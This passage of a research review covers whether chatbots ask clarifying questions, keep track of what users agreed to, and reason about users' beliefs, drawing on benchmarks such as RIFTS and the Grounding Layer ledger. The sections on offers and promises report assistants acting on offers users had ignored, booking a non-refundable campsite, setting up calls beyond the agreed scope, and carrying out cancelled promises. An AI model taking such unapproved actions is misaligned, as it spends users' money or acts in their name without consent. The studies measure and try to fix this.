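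They measured the forecaster's performance by AUC (area under the curve). If we pick one request at random that led to a particular outcome and another that didn't, AUC is the probability that the forecaster rates the first as more likely to have that outcome. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. The forecaster averaged 0.61, while GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51.

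A score of 0.61 is better than chance but weak. The forecaster predicts the user's reaction without access to the answer, and the same request for a poem may get a good poem or a bad one. Shaikh and colleagues reasoned that some requests leave out so much that they cause trouble whatever the answer, and used the forecaster to find them.

### How RIFTS works

To build RIFTS, researchers divided the WildChat requests into training, validation and test sets and trained a separate forecaster on each. From each set, they kept only the requests whose outcome the forecaster had predicted correctly, then took the 150 with the highest predicted probability in each of four categories. This gave 1,800 requests, and removing unsuitable ones left 1,740.

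The categories depend on what the user was likely to do next. The model should ask for clarification if the user was likely to signal trouble, as with "I need to remove a heart", or would probably need to clarify something, as with "What causes tailbone pain?" It should ask a follow-up question if the user was likely to follow up, as with a request to name a technical blog. If the user was likely to do none of these, as with a request to convert one data type to another in the programming language Rust, the model should just answer.

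Each model answered every test request once, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct responses in early 2025 for four of the seven models, and the average for all seven.

| Model | Trouble likely | Clarification likely | Follow-up likely | No question needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 98.6 |
| o3-mini | 4.1 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 97.8 |
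| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 96.4 |
| Average of seven | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 96.1 |

The models were right about 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time when one was. Overall they averaged 23%, below the 33% that Shaikh and colleagues give for guessing. The low average mostly shows that the models almost never asked questions, not that they chose worse than chance. Of the 578 test requests, 139 need no question, so a model that never asks one scores 24%.

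Shaikh and colleagues then tried selective prompting. They added an instruction to ask for clarification when the forecaster predicted trouble or a need to clarify, and an instruction to answer and then ask a follow-up question when it predicted a follow-up. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54%, about 27 points above the best of the other models.

Another simple strategy, asking for clarification every time, would score about 50%, because half of the test requests call for it. That is within about four points of the score with the forecaster's selective prompts, which makes the improvement look smaller.

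The 54% figure is also partly circular. The forecaster that triggered the prompts was trained on the training part of the data, and the one that selected the test requests was trained on the test part, but both learned from the same kind of logs in the same way. If both wrongly treat requests about bitcoin as unclear, the prompts will match the benchmark's answers without helping anyone. Shaikh and colleagues didn't measure whether the new questions led to better answers.

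### What a RIFTS score measures

Keeping only the correct predictions makes the labels more reliable than one would expect from an AUC of 0.61. Every label matches GPT-4o-mini's classification of what the user did next. But each label reflects one user's reaction to one answer, usually from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Another user might have been satisfied, and a newer model might have answered well enough to prevent the problem. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasters learned which requests went wrong for the older models.

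Some requests in the benchmark don't need the response that it counts as correct. "What causes tailbone pain?" has a useful general answer, and the user can add details afterwards. Another request, to predict a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, is clear enough, but the chatbot needs current information about the teams. It can find this information if it can search the web, but not by asking the user a question.

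*Generation Space Size* (2025) divides the categories differently. It groups requests that were likely to lead to a follow-up with those that need no question, and treats both as unambiguous. Under that grouping, a direct answer to the request for a blog name would be reasonable, whereas RIFTS counts it as a failure.

RIFTS scores a single turn, so it gives no credit for a draft that the applicant could quickly correct. A model can also state its assumptions, for example by writing, "I've assumed this is for a nursing post." *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, found that some acknowledge an ambiguity and continue under explicit assumptions. Unlike RIFTS, the study counts this separately from failing to notice the ambiguity.

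### Trouble that users don't report

Counting repairs and restarts finds only the failures that users react to. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it flagged 63% of them as having gone wrong in some way. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no open sign of a problem. Often the user left, or accepted a plausible answer to a different question from the one they had in mind.

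Some users may have left because the answer was useless. This is a problem for RIFTS, which assumes that no question was needed if the user was likely to leave or change the subject.

The 79% is uncertain, though. Most of the conversations had only one user message, and those users may have left satisfied or may never have had a reason to complain in writing. In conversations with several user messages, the share of failures without an open sign was 50%. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed closely about which conversations had failed, with a kappa of 0.84, but two models can share a bias.

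Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced something without clarifying first in 21.7% of its answers, down from 39.5% in the originals, and made silent assumptions in 10.0%, down from 15.8%. It gave more than was asked in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. A model can evidently often answer an unclear request well enough without asking, since far more of Sonnet's answers lacked a clarification than failed. However, the judge was another Claude model, and no user saw the new answers.

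Logs of current models would be better evidence, but public logs lag behind model releases. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses ShareChat, a collection of 129,584 conversations with five chatbots, ending in October 2025. Users chose which conversations to share, so they may have left out dull or embarrassing ones. The same study also uses WildChat data up to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* stops at September 2024 because later data contains huge spikes of activity that doesn't look like conversation.

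### How newer models do

Nobody appears to have published RIFTS scores for the leading models of 2026, but similar tests show that they still ask few clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took complete requests from real users of a commercial assistant and removed information in two steps. For example, one user wanted an article summarized in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first step removes the word "summarize" but keeps the details, and the second leaves only "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers know exactly what is missing, they don't have to rely on predicted reactions, as RIFTS does.

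After the first step, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 1.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.8%. After the second, the rates were 10.8%, 3.6% and 8.4%, respectively. Failing to ask is less worrying after the first step, because anyone who reads "five bullet points" can guess that the user wants a summary. It is harder to justify after the second, when the user might want the article shortened, translated or corrected.

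The newest models may ask more clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, who don't state all their requirements. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. When a question on the information-finding tasks targeted a missing requirement, the agent went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, partly because the simulated users limited what a question could reveal.

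Questions can be useless if a model asks them at the wrong time. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a user means. Without special training, it asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions offered further help, such as adding an item to the shopping cart. The model was no more accurate than a version that never asked.

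Recognising an ambiguity doesn't guarantee a better result either. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested models on long web searches that could go wrong if the model misread the request. Telling the models to look for ambiguity raised their average detection score from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Asking users more questions can also make them less careful. *Is That Clear?* reports an experiment in which 180 participants used an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers the assistant gave each participant broke a stated requirement. Participants who had been asked questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the assistant's answers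 and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The questions may not account for the whole effect, because the assistant also tailored its answers to these participants' preferences, but a user's feeling of being understood is still poor evidence that the chatbot has understood.

### Why logs can't identify the cause

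Suppose a log contains the request "write me a cover letter" and a generic letter in reply. The capacity, use and incentive explanations fit this exchange equally well, because the log doesn't record what the model could have said about the applicant if asked, and often doesn't record what the applicant wanted.

Researchers can separate these explanations only by questioning the model or changing its instructions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The answer to "Who was the president?", for example, depends on the year. In one condition the models answered the questions, and in the other they judged whether each was ambiguous. The table shows some of the results, as percentages.

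| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The first and third columns support this, but the second weakens it. GPT-4.1 called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would have asked far too often. The stronger models could partly distinguish the two, though less well than the first column suggests, and their answers reflected almost none of this ability. These were also older models, and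 in the first condition they were instructed to answer.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they instructed Qwen3.5-27B to ask about missing information. The instruction raised its rate of asking from 1.6% to 38.4% after the first step of removing information from the requests, and from 2.0% to 47.2% after the second. They take this as confirmation that the model already had the ability, but that a habit of answering directly, acquired in later training, suppressed it. The low rates in models of every size fit that view. But with the same instruction, Qwen also asked for more information on 42.8% of the complete requests. The instruction made it ask more often without making it much better at distinguishing incomplete requests from complete ones, as the capacity explanation would predict.

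In *ABISS* (2026), models turned people's questions into database queries and could ask for clarification up to three times. Each ambiguous question had two readings. The models answered without asking in 51% of conversations when their unasked answers nearly always took the same reading, but in only 22% when neither reading dominated so strongly. A habit of answering can't be the whole explanation for this difference. The models were evidently more willing to ask when no reading stood out, so they must have had some sense of which meaning was more likely. They went wrong when a user meant the less usual one.

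## Keeping track of what has been agreed

Suppose a chatbot offers to leave a job applicant's two-year employment gap out of all her future letters, and she replies by asking how to format her CV. The chatbot may know that the gap embarrasses her, but she hasn't agreed to the offer. If it silently omits the gap from the next letter, it is treating its own suggestion as her instruction.

To avoid this, the chatbot has to remember what was suggested, who suggested it, and whether the other person accepted it. It also has to remember where the agreement applies, since the applicant might agree to leave the gap out for agency work but not for a hospital job. Clark and Schaefer's acceptance phase covers only part of this, because it establishes that the listener has understood, and the applicant could understand the offer without wanting it.

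### Following what two people share

In *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024) turned four recorded telephone conversations into a test called Common-ToM. For each claim that came up, they had labelled how strongly each speaker believed it and whether each speaker took it to be common ground. They labelled the speakers separately because one person can wrongly take a claim to be common ground. In one call, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B answers, "No. I am smoking." Before the answer, A has no belief about whether B is smoking. Afterwards, both believe that B is, and each can assume that the other does too. The test's questions are about what A believes, what B thinks A believes, and what A thinks B thinks A believes.

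Of the 7,374 yes-or-no questions, 2,104 come from a conversation kept for testing. GPT-4 answered 63.4% of these correctly and GPT-3.5 57.0%, while answering "no" every time would score 54%. Two graduate students answered 80% of a sample of 60 correctly. Their accuracy fell from 85% on questions with one layer of belief to 75% on questions with three.

The researchers also built a system, ReCoG, that first predicts what each speaker believes, then uses fixed rules to work out the common ground and answer the question. It scored 71.0%, which they take as evidence that models need an explicit record of beliefs. But the rules in its last step are the same ones that produced the official answers, an advantage GPT-4 and the students didn't have. For example, if A is certain of something, the rules also count "A believes it is possibly true" as correct, which a sensible person might dispute.

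In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) had models read transcripts of six team conversations, totaling 1,142 utterances. In each, a searcher walks through a building looking for boxes while a director guides the searcher over an audio link, using a map that is partly wrong. After each utterance, the models recorded any change in what each person believed, wanted, had committed to or thought the other believed, and any "Common Belief" the two now held. A commitment required explicit agreement to do something. Two students made the same kind of record from the transcripts, and people who could also watch video of the search made a reference version.

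The table gives the number of mismatches with the reference across all six conversations.

| Record made by | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 |
| People, transcript only | 958 | 383 | 233 |

The students invented far fewer beliefs than any of the models but contradicted the reference more often. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz call the human performance "far from perfect" and conclude that some of the models' errors reflect the difficulty of the task. For instance, a transcript doesn't show a turn that the searcher made without mentioning it.

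The comparison between models and people is weak, however, because language models counted the errors. Each model checked its own record, and Claude checked the students'. When the researchers went through one conversation by hand, they found that 89 of the 187 errors Claude had reported in the students' record weren't errors. The same was true of 22 of the 177 errors reported in o3-mini's record. The students therefore probably did better than the table suggests. Gemma may have reported only one omission because it failed to detect others. The counts also don't separate commitments from other entries, so they don't show how well the models recorded what people had agreed to do.

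### Solving puzzles with a chatbot

The models in these two studies only read conversations. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had the model take part. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1. In each puzzle, a helper who could see a target pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place and where. The person was the helper in half of the pairs, and the model was the helper in the other half. Half of the helpers could see the worker's progress. The same pieces kept coming up, so a pair could save effort by agreeing on short names for them.

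In earlier experiments, pairs of people settled on such names and needed fewer words as they went on. Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 became no more accurate over the four puzzles and shared few names. People wrote "the checkerboard", while the model kept repeating longer descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". People did most of the adapting. For example, they began to use the pieces' identification numbers when GPT-4.1 mentioned them.

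Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress. In earlier research, pairs of people checked with each other more when the helper lacked that view. These pairs needed to do the same, but they asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs. One participant asked GPT-4.1, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to give the same instruction in the next puzzle.

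Poelitz and colleagues describe the second case as forgetting, but the scope of the rotation may also have been unclear, since nobody had said that it applied to every puzzle. The researchers limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1. They compared the model with published results rather than with pairs of people doing the same task, so the puzzle or the typing may account for some of the differences.

Models can also have trouble using information from earlier in a conversation. Mohapatra and colleagues wrote 400 questions that refer to things indirectly, such as "the sofa in the TV room" in a conversation that mentions several sofas. In a check, people answered 87.5% correctly. On location questions from one set of conversations, Llama 3.1 8B got 38% right when given the whole conversation, 26% with a summary, and 16% or less with retrieved excerpts.

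A follow-up, *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue* (Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues, 2026), had models build a record of each scene as the conversation went on. Text records and simple sketches each worked better than reasoning from the whole conversation, and using both worked best. In the sketches, coloured outlines distinguish objects the speakers have confirmed from those the model has only assumed.

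### Offers that users accept or ignore

The same distinction matters more when an assistant can send messages or spend money. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that remember users from one session to the next. In the paper's opening example, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without checking with the user each time. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask the user first.

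The test set has 160 scenarios of this kind, each with five versions, for a total of 800 test cases. In four versions, the assistant makes an offer, and the user accepts it, ignores it, accepts it with a restriction, or accepts it and later changes it. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the offer. The histories cover 18 sessions over two to five months. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In the version where the user ignores the offer, they instead ask, "How do I get grass stains out of jeans?"

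The main score, sensitivity, compares the accepted and ignored versions of a scenario when they call for different actions:

sensitivity = pairs with both responses right / all pairs.

To get a pair right, the assistant must act on the accepted offer and ask about the ignored one. An assistant that always acts or always asks therefore scores 0.

Four models had sensitivities between 0.00 and 0.23 with four different memory systems, and between 0.03 and 0.14 with the full history instead. The memory systems were not bad in general. With Qwen3.8-Flash, one of them, LangMem, scored 0.75 on an existing test of users' changing preferences, but its sensitivity was 0.23.

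Scores this close to zero mostly reflect a strong tendency to act, or to ask, in both versions, because a model that acted on a random half of all offers, whatever the user had said, would get about a quarter of the pairs right. A smaller experiment with 40 of the scenarios gives a more direct measure. With the full history, DeepSeek-Flash acted without asking on 60% of the offers that users had explicitly accepted and 47% of those they had ignored. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

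The models also applied arrangements too widely. In one history, a user agrees to video "for calls with Leah only". Given the full history, all four models set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor, Priya, without asking.

Chen and colleagues used small or inexpensive models for these tests: GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash. The leading models of 2026 might do better.

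### Where the information was lost

A memory system writes down parts of a conversation and retrieves some of them when a new request arrives. It can fail to record that a user ignored an offer, record this but fail to retrieve it, or retrieve it without any effect on the model. Chen and colleagues found all three problems, in proportions that varied by system.

The writing stage accounted for the largest share of LangMem's errors, at 46%. In one history, the assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replies by asking when her passport expires. LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's preference. All four models later bought an audiobook on that basis, and Qwen's explanation cited "your preference".

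Another system, A-Mem, usually stored the user's reply but didn't retrieve it. The evidence of acceptance was recoverable from 94% of its stored memories but from none of those it retrieved. A reply such as "Perfect, make that the default" shares few words with a later request about a birthday party, so a search for relevant memories misses it. With the full history, neither storage nor retrieval could fail, and 71% of the errors occurred even though the necessary evidence was in the model's input.

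Two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had the same problem as LangMem. When they stored an offer that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases. With Qwen as the underlying model, turning on memory made Hermes act on ignored offers 14 percentage points more often. Memory also reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation by 24 percentage points. A user might well find the assistant more helpful until it did something she hadn't agreed to.

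Storing more about the offers made models more likely to act on ones the user had ignored. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the offers to the memories that Qwen received from a system called Mem0, the share of ignored offers it acted on rose from 26% to 53%. In one case with a different memory system, three models asked before booking a campsite with a non-refundable $95 deposit. When the memory also included the assistant's earlier offer to book campsites automatically, all three booked the campsite.

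With Mem0, recording whether the user had accepted each offer brought Qwen's rate back down to 29%, which reversed most of the increase but was no better than the original memory. In a separate experiment, the models received only the offers, without a memory system. Adding whether the user had accepted raised Qwen's sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.34 and DeepSeek's from 0.07 to 0.41, but Gemini's stayed near zero.

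### Adding a ledger of arrangements

Chen and colleagues then built the Grounding Layer, which can be added to existing assistants without retraining them. After each session, DeepSeek-Flash updates a ledger of arrangements, noting who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and which words in the conversation support the entry. Before the assistant takes an action with consequences, the model identifies the relevant entry, and fixed rules determine whether the assistant may go ahead or must ask. A second check searches the original conversation for anything the ledger missed.

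The researchers tested the layer with DeepSeek and Qwen, giving each model either the full history or one of four memory systems. Sensitivity rose in all ten combinations. With the full history, DeepSeek's score went up from 0.06 to 0.56, and Qwen's went up from 0.13 to 0.49. The rate of unauthorised action, which counts ignored offers and cases outside the agreed limits, fell from 51% to 13% for DeepSeek and from 53% to 12% for Qwen.

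These gains may overstate the benefit in real use, because the layer's rules about when to act closely match the rules that determine the benchmark's correct answers. The ledger also didn't produce all of the gains. In a test with the memory system MemOS, the researchers removed the ledger but kept the rules and access to the original conversation. Qwen's sensitivity was 0.13 with MemOS alone, 0.36 with the rules and the conversation, and 0.41 with the ledger as well. The last increase could be due to chance. For DeepSeek, the figures were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.44, so the ledger made a clearer difference.

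### Theory of mind, memory or policy

An assistant may act on an offer the user ignored because it wrongly infers that the user agreed, which would be a failure of theory of mind. It may also have lost the information about whether the user agreed, which is a memory failure, or lack a suitable rule for when it needs permission, which is a policy failure.

Poor theory of mind is the least convincing explanation for Chen and colleagues' results. A question about grass stains is not an acceptance, and DeepSeek could recognise this well enough to write a ledger that, with the accompanying checks, greatly improved its behaviour. It had the same conversations available when it scored 0.06. This resembles the gap between inference and action in SimpleToM, where models correctly answered that a character didn't know something but predicted her behaviour as if she did.

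Reasoning before acting didn't close the gap either. With the full history, it raised DeepSeek's sensitivity only from 0.06 to 0.16. When the researchers stated whether the user had accepted each offer, reasoning raised it from 0.43 to 0.73. The statement gave the model the answer but also showed that acceptance was relevant, so we can't tell which helped more.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from policy more directly. In the test, an assistant in a workplace chat promises Alice that it will book a room once an agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request. The assistant should drop the promise if the cancellation comes from Alice or someone she has put in charge, but should normally check with her if it comes from another colleague. The researchers ran 1,440 such episodes with each of six models, including some larger than those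 in Chen and colleagues' study.

The smaller and larger models made opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of cases after the person it was made to had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation but still booked the room when the agenda was ready. Qwen3.8-27B never did this. But when a colleague cancelled instead, it dropped the promise 89% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did so 83% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B also failed to carry out 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol failed to carry out 17%, so some of these cases had another cause.

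The two mistakes needed different remedies. Qwen3.8-27B often dropped a promise without checking after hearing from someone who had no right to cancel it. Adding a paragraph that stated who could cancel a request reduced this from 64% of cases to 21%. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 67% of validly cancelled promises, and the same paragraph reduced this only to 62%. When the model kept its own ledger of promises and their status, the rate fell to 6%, but without the paragraph it often recorded invalid cancellations as valid. Another OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, handled 49% of cases correctly with the paragraph alone and 83% with the paragraph and a ledger.

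So the smaller models mainly lost track of what had happened, while the larger ones mainly lacked a rule for when to act on a cancellation. Whether the larger models failed is partly a matter of opinion, because in many offices an assistant would reasonably cancel a room when a colleague said to. Wei and colleagues also wrote the chats from scripts, which usually make a cancellation easy to recognise.

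Real users are often less clear, and theory of mind might matter more in these cases. Chen and colleagues examined 395 offers made by chatbots in WildChat and found that users explicitly accepted only 7% of them. Users ignored 24% and went along with another 41% without saying that they agreed. For example, a user whose assistant offers to sign her up for in-person classes from now on might reply, "Email me the schedule and the address." She evidently wants this class, but she may not want the assistant to choose for her next time. When Chen and colleagues put replies like this into 40 of their scenarios, DeepSeek later acted without asking in 31% of cases, the same rate as when the user had ignored the offer. The rate after explicit acceptance was 43%. They didn't mark these actions as right or wrong, because the reply doesn't settle what the user wants in future.

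## Training models to reason about users' mental states

The capacity explanation holds that chatbots ground poorly because they represent their users' minds poorly. If so, improving their theory of mind should improve their conversations. Researchers can raise a model's scores on theory-of-mind tests in several ways, and a few groups have checked whether the same methods help users.

### Filtering what a character knows

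The simplest method changes only the prompt. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits each false-belief question into two steps. In one story, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man replaces it with oat milk while she isn't looking, and a customer gets the drink. The model is first given the whole story and asked which events the woman knows about. It is then given only those events and asked what kind of latte she thinks the customer got. The shortened story doesn't mention oat milk, so nothing in it suggests that answer.

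With this method, called SimToM, GPT-4 answered 87.8% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly, compared with 25.5% when it answered directly and 74.3% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-3.5 improved from 67.3% to 81.0%, but it improved much less when Wilf and colleagues put both steps into a single prompt.

The model did the filtering itself, so it already had the ability it needed. This is better evidence that models fail to use the ability than that they lack it. But filtering only removes information, so it can't supply details the user left out, such as which job a cover letter is for.

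### Training on belief questions

Developers can also train a model on such questions, either by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers or by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) gave 1.1 points for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format, and nothing for any answer in the wrong format.

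Training Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three sets of questions produced seven models. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its false-belief questions from 27% to 91.5%. But when the same model had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question about it, a different kind of question about FANToM conversations, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43.0% before training. On OpenToM, a set of stories not used in training, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

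Hi-ToM includes questions on up to fourth-order beliefs, about what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. A model trained only on the first three orders scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on them, and 94.2% on the fourth. Higher-order questions should be harder, so Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model had learned a pattern in the stories.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that the answer in Hi-ToM is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. This shortcut alone gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. Zhong and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in eight sets of questions and found them in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

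Training Qwen2.5-7B on sets that had passed this check gave better results. On OpenToM, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 83.1% with fine-tuning and 89.1% with reinforcement learning. Training only on first-order questions also raised accuracy on second-order ones, from 45.7% to 65.3% with fine-tuning and 74.3% with reinforcement learning. Changing a word such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too, lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 17 points and the reinforcement learning model's by 8.

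Reinforcement learning on better questions can therefore teach models more than the format of a test. But the gains were smaller on tests less like the training data. The model trained on OpenToM gained 43 points on OpenToM and only 3 on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. It gained 9 on ExploreToM, but Zhong and colleagues had found shortcuts in that set. All of these tests measure only literal theory of mind.

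The shortcuts may also have misled earlier researchers about which training method is better. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM, at 86.5% against 84.5%, but reduced the model's score on a set of school maths problems almost to zero. A developer who trained a chatbot this way could raise its score on belief questions at the expense of a skill that users need.

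### Rewarding better help as well as better inference

Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a task closer to a chatbot's work. As in their SynchToM test, the model had to infer a mistaken user's belief and profile and propose a solution. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward had four parts:

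reward = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × profile + 0.4 × solution.

Suppose that each part is scored from 0 to 1 and that two hypothetical answers both use the correct format. The first scores 0.6 for belief, 0.4 for profile and 0.5 for solution, for a reward of 0.55. The second scores 0.3 for belief, 0.3 for profile and 0.8 for solution, for a reward of 0.57. Training would favour the second answer, although it describes the user less well. A model could therefore earn more reward by solving problems without understanding users any better.

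The 6,522 training cases covered software, education and preferences, but not culture. The table gives the scores before and after training, with ten turns of the user's history.

| Domain | Solution | Belief | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 65.56 → 67.98 | 44.28 → 45.83 | 32.91 → 30.79 |
| Culture | 41.85 → 48.03 | 54.88 → 54.29 | 28.33 → 21.79 |
| Software | 48.10 → 50.47 | 51.65 → 57.81 | 39.41 → 39.82 |
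| Education | 54.03 → 56.74 | 48.28 → 52.32 | 31.19 → 29.04 |

Solutions improved in all four domains, most of all in culture, which the model was not trained on. But profile scores fell in three of the four, so solutions could improve without better profiles. In the culture cases, the belief score also fell slightly. Because 40% of the reward was for the solution, the model may simply have learned to make better use of the troubleshooting history. Testing whether the belief and profile rewards contributed to the improvement would require training another model on the solution reward alone.

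Training lowered the solution score in the culture cases from 23.79 to 13.64 when the model had no history, as with a new user's first message.

A second experiment, which involved no training, fits the capacity explanation better. Ruan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the best descriptions of the user's belief and profile from a group of three models. Its solution scores rose by up to 12 points in the culture cases and by less in the other domains. A weak model can evidently benefit from a better account of the user from another model.

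### Whether better test scores help users

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested the remedy most directly. They applied two prompts and two kinds of training, one of which was reinforcement learning, to Llama 3.1 8B. They applied the same methods, except reinforcement learning, to GPT-4o. Then they measured how well each version helped users.

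The perspective-taking prompt, adapted from SimToM, instructed the model to consider how much the user knew, what they wanted to achieve, what they might have misunderstood and what information they lacked before answering. The other prompt, foresee and reflect, instructed the model to infer the user's underlying goal, predict follow-up questions and include the answers. The researchers used ExploreToM for fine-tuning and followed Lu and colleagues' method for reinforcement learning. They rewrote the training stories in the first person by replacing the main character's name with "I". The conversion was crude, and one training question begins, "In which room does I think that Liam will search".

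Gong and colleagues first checked that the techniques raised scores on written tests. On 1,200 Hi-ToM questions rewritten in the same way, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.0% to between 50.7% and 52.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Llama's rose from 33.5% to about 38% with either prompt or with fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, raising Llama's score on rewritten ToMi questions from 60.5% to 80.6%.

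Gong and colleagues next ran simulated conversations on nine tasks from four datasets. ChatBench turns exam questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning into conversations between a user and a chatbot. CollabLLM supplied 100 coding tasks and 100 document-editing tasks. MentalChat16K and Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC) each supplied 300 conversations about mental health and personal problems. For these last two datasets, the researchers scored replies on seven qualities, including listening, empathy and safety.

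Finally, they recruited 100 people, 50 for each model. Each participant chose one of six problems, such as a break-up, a job crisis or poor sleep, and discussed it for three rounds. In each round, the participant ranked unlabelled replies from all the versions of the model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. The table gives the main results, and a lower rank is better.

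| Model | Technique | ChatBench (%) | MentalChat16K | ESC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 83.2 | 7.37 | 7.36 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | Foresee and reflect | 83.4 | 7.58 | 7.54 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | Perspective-taking | 82.6 | 7.58 | 7.42 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 7.40 | 7.47 | 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 71.4 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 3.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Foresee and reflect | 71.0 | 7.39 | 7.50 | 2.97 |
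| Llama 3.1 8B | Perspective-taking | 69.9 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 7.36 | 7.39 | 2.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 70.8 | 7.38 | 7.39 | 3.08 |

No technique significantly improved either model on the exam questions, coding or editing. Fine-tuning made Llama significantly worse at physics, by 6.6 points. The coding and editing experiments had only 100 tasks each, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

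The techniques helped more with emotional support, at least with GPT-4o. Both prompts raised its overall MentalChat16K score by a statistically significant 0.21 points. With Llama, the perspective-taking prompt also helped a little, but reinforcement learning lowered ethics scores by 0.35 points on one dataset and 0.40 on the other. The version of Llama that had gained 20 points on ToMi was therefore no better overall at supporting people, and slightly worse on ESC.

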